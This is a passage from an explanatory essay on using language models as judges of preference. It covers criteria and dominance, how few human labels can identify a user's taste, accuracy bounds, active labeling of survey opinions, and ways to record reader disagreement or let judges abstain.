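| Dominance | 42 | Which criteria count, and which end of each is better |
| Overall quality is the sum of a score for imagery and a score for meter | 36 | That the criteria do not interact |
| Each step up on a criterion adds the same amount | 4 | How far apart the levels are |
| A given ratio between the weights | 1 | How much meter counts compared with imagery |

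Dominance does most of the narrowing and, unlike transitivity, excludes the reverse of every order it allows. It can do this because someone has already decided that vivid imagery is better than dull imagery. But if Sibley is right that a regular meter can help one poem and hurt another, the rule "more regular is better" will produce labels that are consistent but sometimes wrong.

The nine comparisons that dominance leaves open seem to be where real judges differ. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares 19 models as judges. When two of them chose opposite winners, they still agreed on the responses' individual attributes 82% to 90% of the time, which suggests that they detected similar qualities but weighted them differently. This figure covers only attributes on which both judges gave stable answers, often less than a quarter of the total, so the judges may disagree more about the rest.

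Criteria can also be matters of taste. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used 48 stories on which three experts had answered yes-no questions about qualities such as originality of form, and the experts often disagreed even on these questions. Naming the criteria also doesn't make a model's verdicts much more consistent. When Xu and colleagues gave their judges a checklist, the number of cycles fell only marginally.

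### Stating whose standard applies

How much a written principle narrows the answer depends on how consistently people apply it. In the experiment with sun poems, the instruction "prefer the poem that mentions the sun" would have reduced the 2^N possible labelings of N pairs to one. "Prefer the more helpful response" leaves many more labelings possible because people apply it differently. Mahbub and colleagues point out that even Constitutional AI, a method that trains assistants on written principles, relied on worked examples to show how to apply them.

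A program can also name a group of people without spelling out their views, but this helps only if the model has already learned roughly what those views are. Mahbub and colleagues used this approach with ICM and also tried five smaller models. Across all six models and four datasets, ICM's labels did better than correct labels in 8 of 24 combinations. But the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets.

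Individuals are harder to describe. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four model judges predicted which outputs of a personalized research tool its users would dislike. The judges could see the user's papers, actions and highlights, along with six examples, but they did no better than a program that always guessed "liked". That program would be right two-thirds of the time, because the test included two liked outputs for every disliked one.

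Training a judge on one person's past verdicts may work better. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with each expert using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their method reached 0.36 to 0.43, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for ordinary fine-tuning. This gain may be overstated. The method adds a score for how much the expert's written explanation changes the model's judgment, and an explanation usually reveals the verdict. If the test used these scores, the judge had information about the verdict that it wouldn't have for a new story.

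### A few human labels

Human labels can reveal a standard that nobody has put into words. Suppose a model has 1,000 candidate concepts of a better poem, one of which is the user's, and the user labels the better poem in each pair without mistakes. If the remaining concepts split evenly over each pair, every label eliminates half of them, so ten labels are enough to identify the user's concept, because 2^10 = 1,024. That concept then determines the labels of all the other pairs, however many there are.

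For the sun poems, let "mentions the sun" be one of the 1,000 concepts, and suppose each of the others independently has a 50% chance of agreeing with it on any given pair. If the user labels ten randomly chosen pairs, there is only a 38% chance that the labels rule out all the other concepts. With 15 labels, the chance is 97%. Choosing pairs that divide the concepts evenly reduces the number of labels needed, but the program has to work out beforehand what each concept implies for each pair. Mistakes increase the number needed. If one label in ten is wrong, each label carries at most 0.53 bits of information, and identifying one of 1,000 concepts takes about 10 bits, so the user needs at least about 19 labels.

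Some explanations of a user's taste can't be told apart by adding more labels from the same dataset. If every sunny poem in the dataset also mentions warmth and no other poem does, the labels can't show whether the user likes sunshine or warmth. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for a new poem that has one without the other, such as a poem about a warm kitchen at night.

All of this depends on the list of concepts, which comes from the model's prior. If the prior instead makes all 2^N labelings equally likely, a label for one pair leaves every other pair at 50%, so each of the N pairs needs its own label. Ten labels for 1,000 pairs would leave 2^990 labelings. If a user's taste isn't on the list, a few labels similarly can't identify it, but the program may still assign high probability to the nearest listed concept.

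The lower bound that Qiu and colleagues prove on a learner's accuracy depends on the prior in a similar way. If P is the prior probability of the correct labeling and N is the number of known labels, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2 log₂ P + log₂ e

With P = 1/1,000, a guarantee of 90% accuracy at 95% confidence takes about 5,100 labels. This is far more than ten because the bound has to hold in the worst case. If all labelings of M pairs are equally likely, P is 2^−M, and the bound stays below zero until the number of labels exceeds four times the number of pairs. (The theorem draws pairs at random, so the same pair can come up more than once.)

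Fixing a single label can sometimes change many others. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search on four different parts of the data for each of the three countries whose opinions ICM predicted worst. After each search, they fixed the label of the survey question on which the model was least certain to the human answer, then searched again. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the question.

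| Country | Least certain question | Standard active learning | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |

For Nigeria, accuracy rose by 33 percentage points with only four human labels, one per search. Such a large effect makes sense if the label pushed the search from one coherent set of opinions to another. But these runs all used the same random seed, and ICM can be sensitive to its starting labels, so some of the differences may be luck.

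An extra label reduces some kinds of uncertainty but not others. A model might give poem A a 50% chance of being preferred because it assigns near-certainty to an even split among readers, or because it assigns equal odds to 90% and 10% of readers preferring A. In the second case, one random reader's vote for A raises the model's estimate for the next reader to 82%, while in the first case the estimate stays at about 50%. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty so that a buyer can pay for labels that will improve the model's estimates.

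### Recording disagreement

Where readers disagree, a program could record what percentage prefer each option. "A is better than B" then becomes "70% of readers prefer A to B", a factual claim that a survey can check. Someone still has to choose which readers to count, since the percentage may differ between poets and schoolchildren.

Transitivity also limits such percentages. A reader with a transitive ranking can accept at most two of the claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200%. The percentages for Ana, Ben and Cleo total exactly 200%, with two-thirds support for each claim, so none needs correcting. If all three claims had 80% support, either some readers' preferences would be cyclic or the percentages would be wrong. This check is weaker than ordinary transitivity, but it doesn't require overruling a majority.

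The easiest way to get percentages is to use the judge's own probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's most probable score with its average score. Suppose a judge gives one poem a 60% chance of deserving a 7 and a 40% chance of deserving a 3, and is certain that another deserves a 6. The first poem wins by 7 to 6 on the most probable score, but the second wins by 6 to 5.4 on the average. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 tests. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time without written reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 88%. Written reasoning made the probabilities more concentrated and often lowered accuracy.

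These tests measured how well a judge picks the response that people prefer, not whether its probabilities match the division of opinion. Other evidence suggests that a model's probabilities often don't match it. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people and models recommended what to do in everyday situations. Even where people were split about evenly, a model's repeated answers usually agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

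Combining several models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the votes of nine models with those of 100 human annotators on whether one sentence follows from another. The gap between the two distributions averaged 0.19 on the items with the least human disagreement and 0.35 on those with the most, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Part of this increase is due to the small panel, because even nine people drawn at random would show an average gap of 0.14 if the population were evenly split, but none if it were unanimous. The rest fits the paper's explanation that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

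A developer can also train a model on the disagreement among annotators. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to items on which annotators disagree and rewards the model for matching the distribution of their answers. It improved both the match with human opinion and ordinary classification compared with training on majority labels. The method requires several human labels per item, an expense that unsupervised methods are meant to avoid.

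Alternatively, the model can decline to choose. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions could pick "Unknown/Hard to Say", and were less certain when three human annotators disagreed. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) builds the same option into its predictions of one person's verdicts by first asking whether the person has a preference, then which way it goes. For numerical scores, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) replaces the judge's single score with a set of plausible ones and treats a wide set as a sign that the judgment is unreliable.

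Allowing abstention also creates problems. Xu and colleagues found that letting judges declare ties led to more violations of transitivity, although some of these may be harmless cases like Chang's drinks. In ICM, adding a third label, "no single answer", would bring back the collapse that the consistency constraint is meant to prevent. If every pair has that label, no two labels clash, and the model can predict each one from the others almost perfectly. Avoiding this would require limiting how often the program may abstain, or showing it some pairs on which people disagree.
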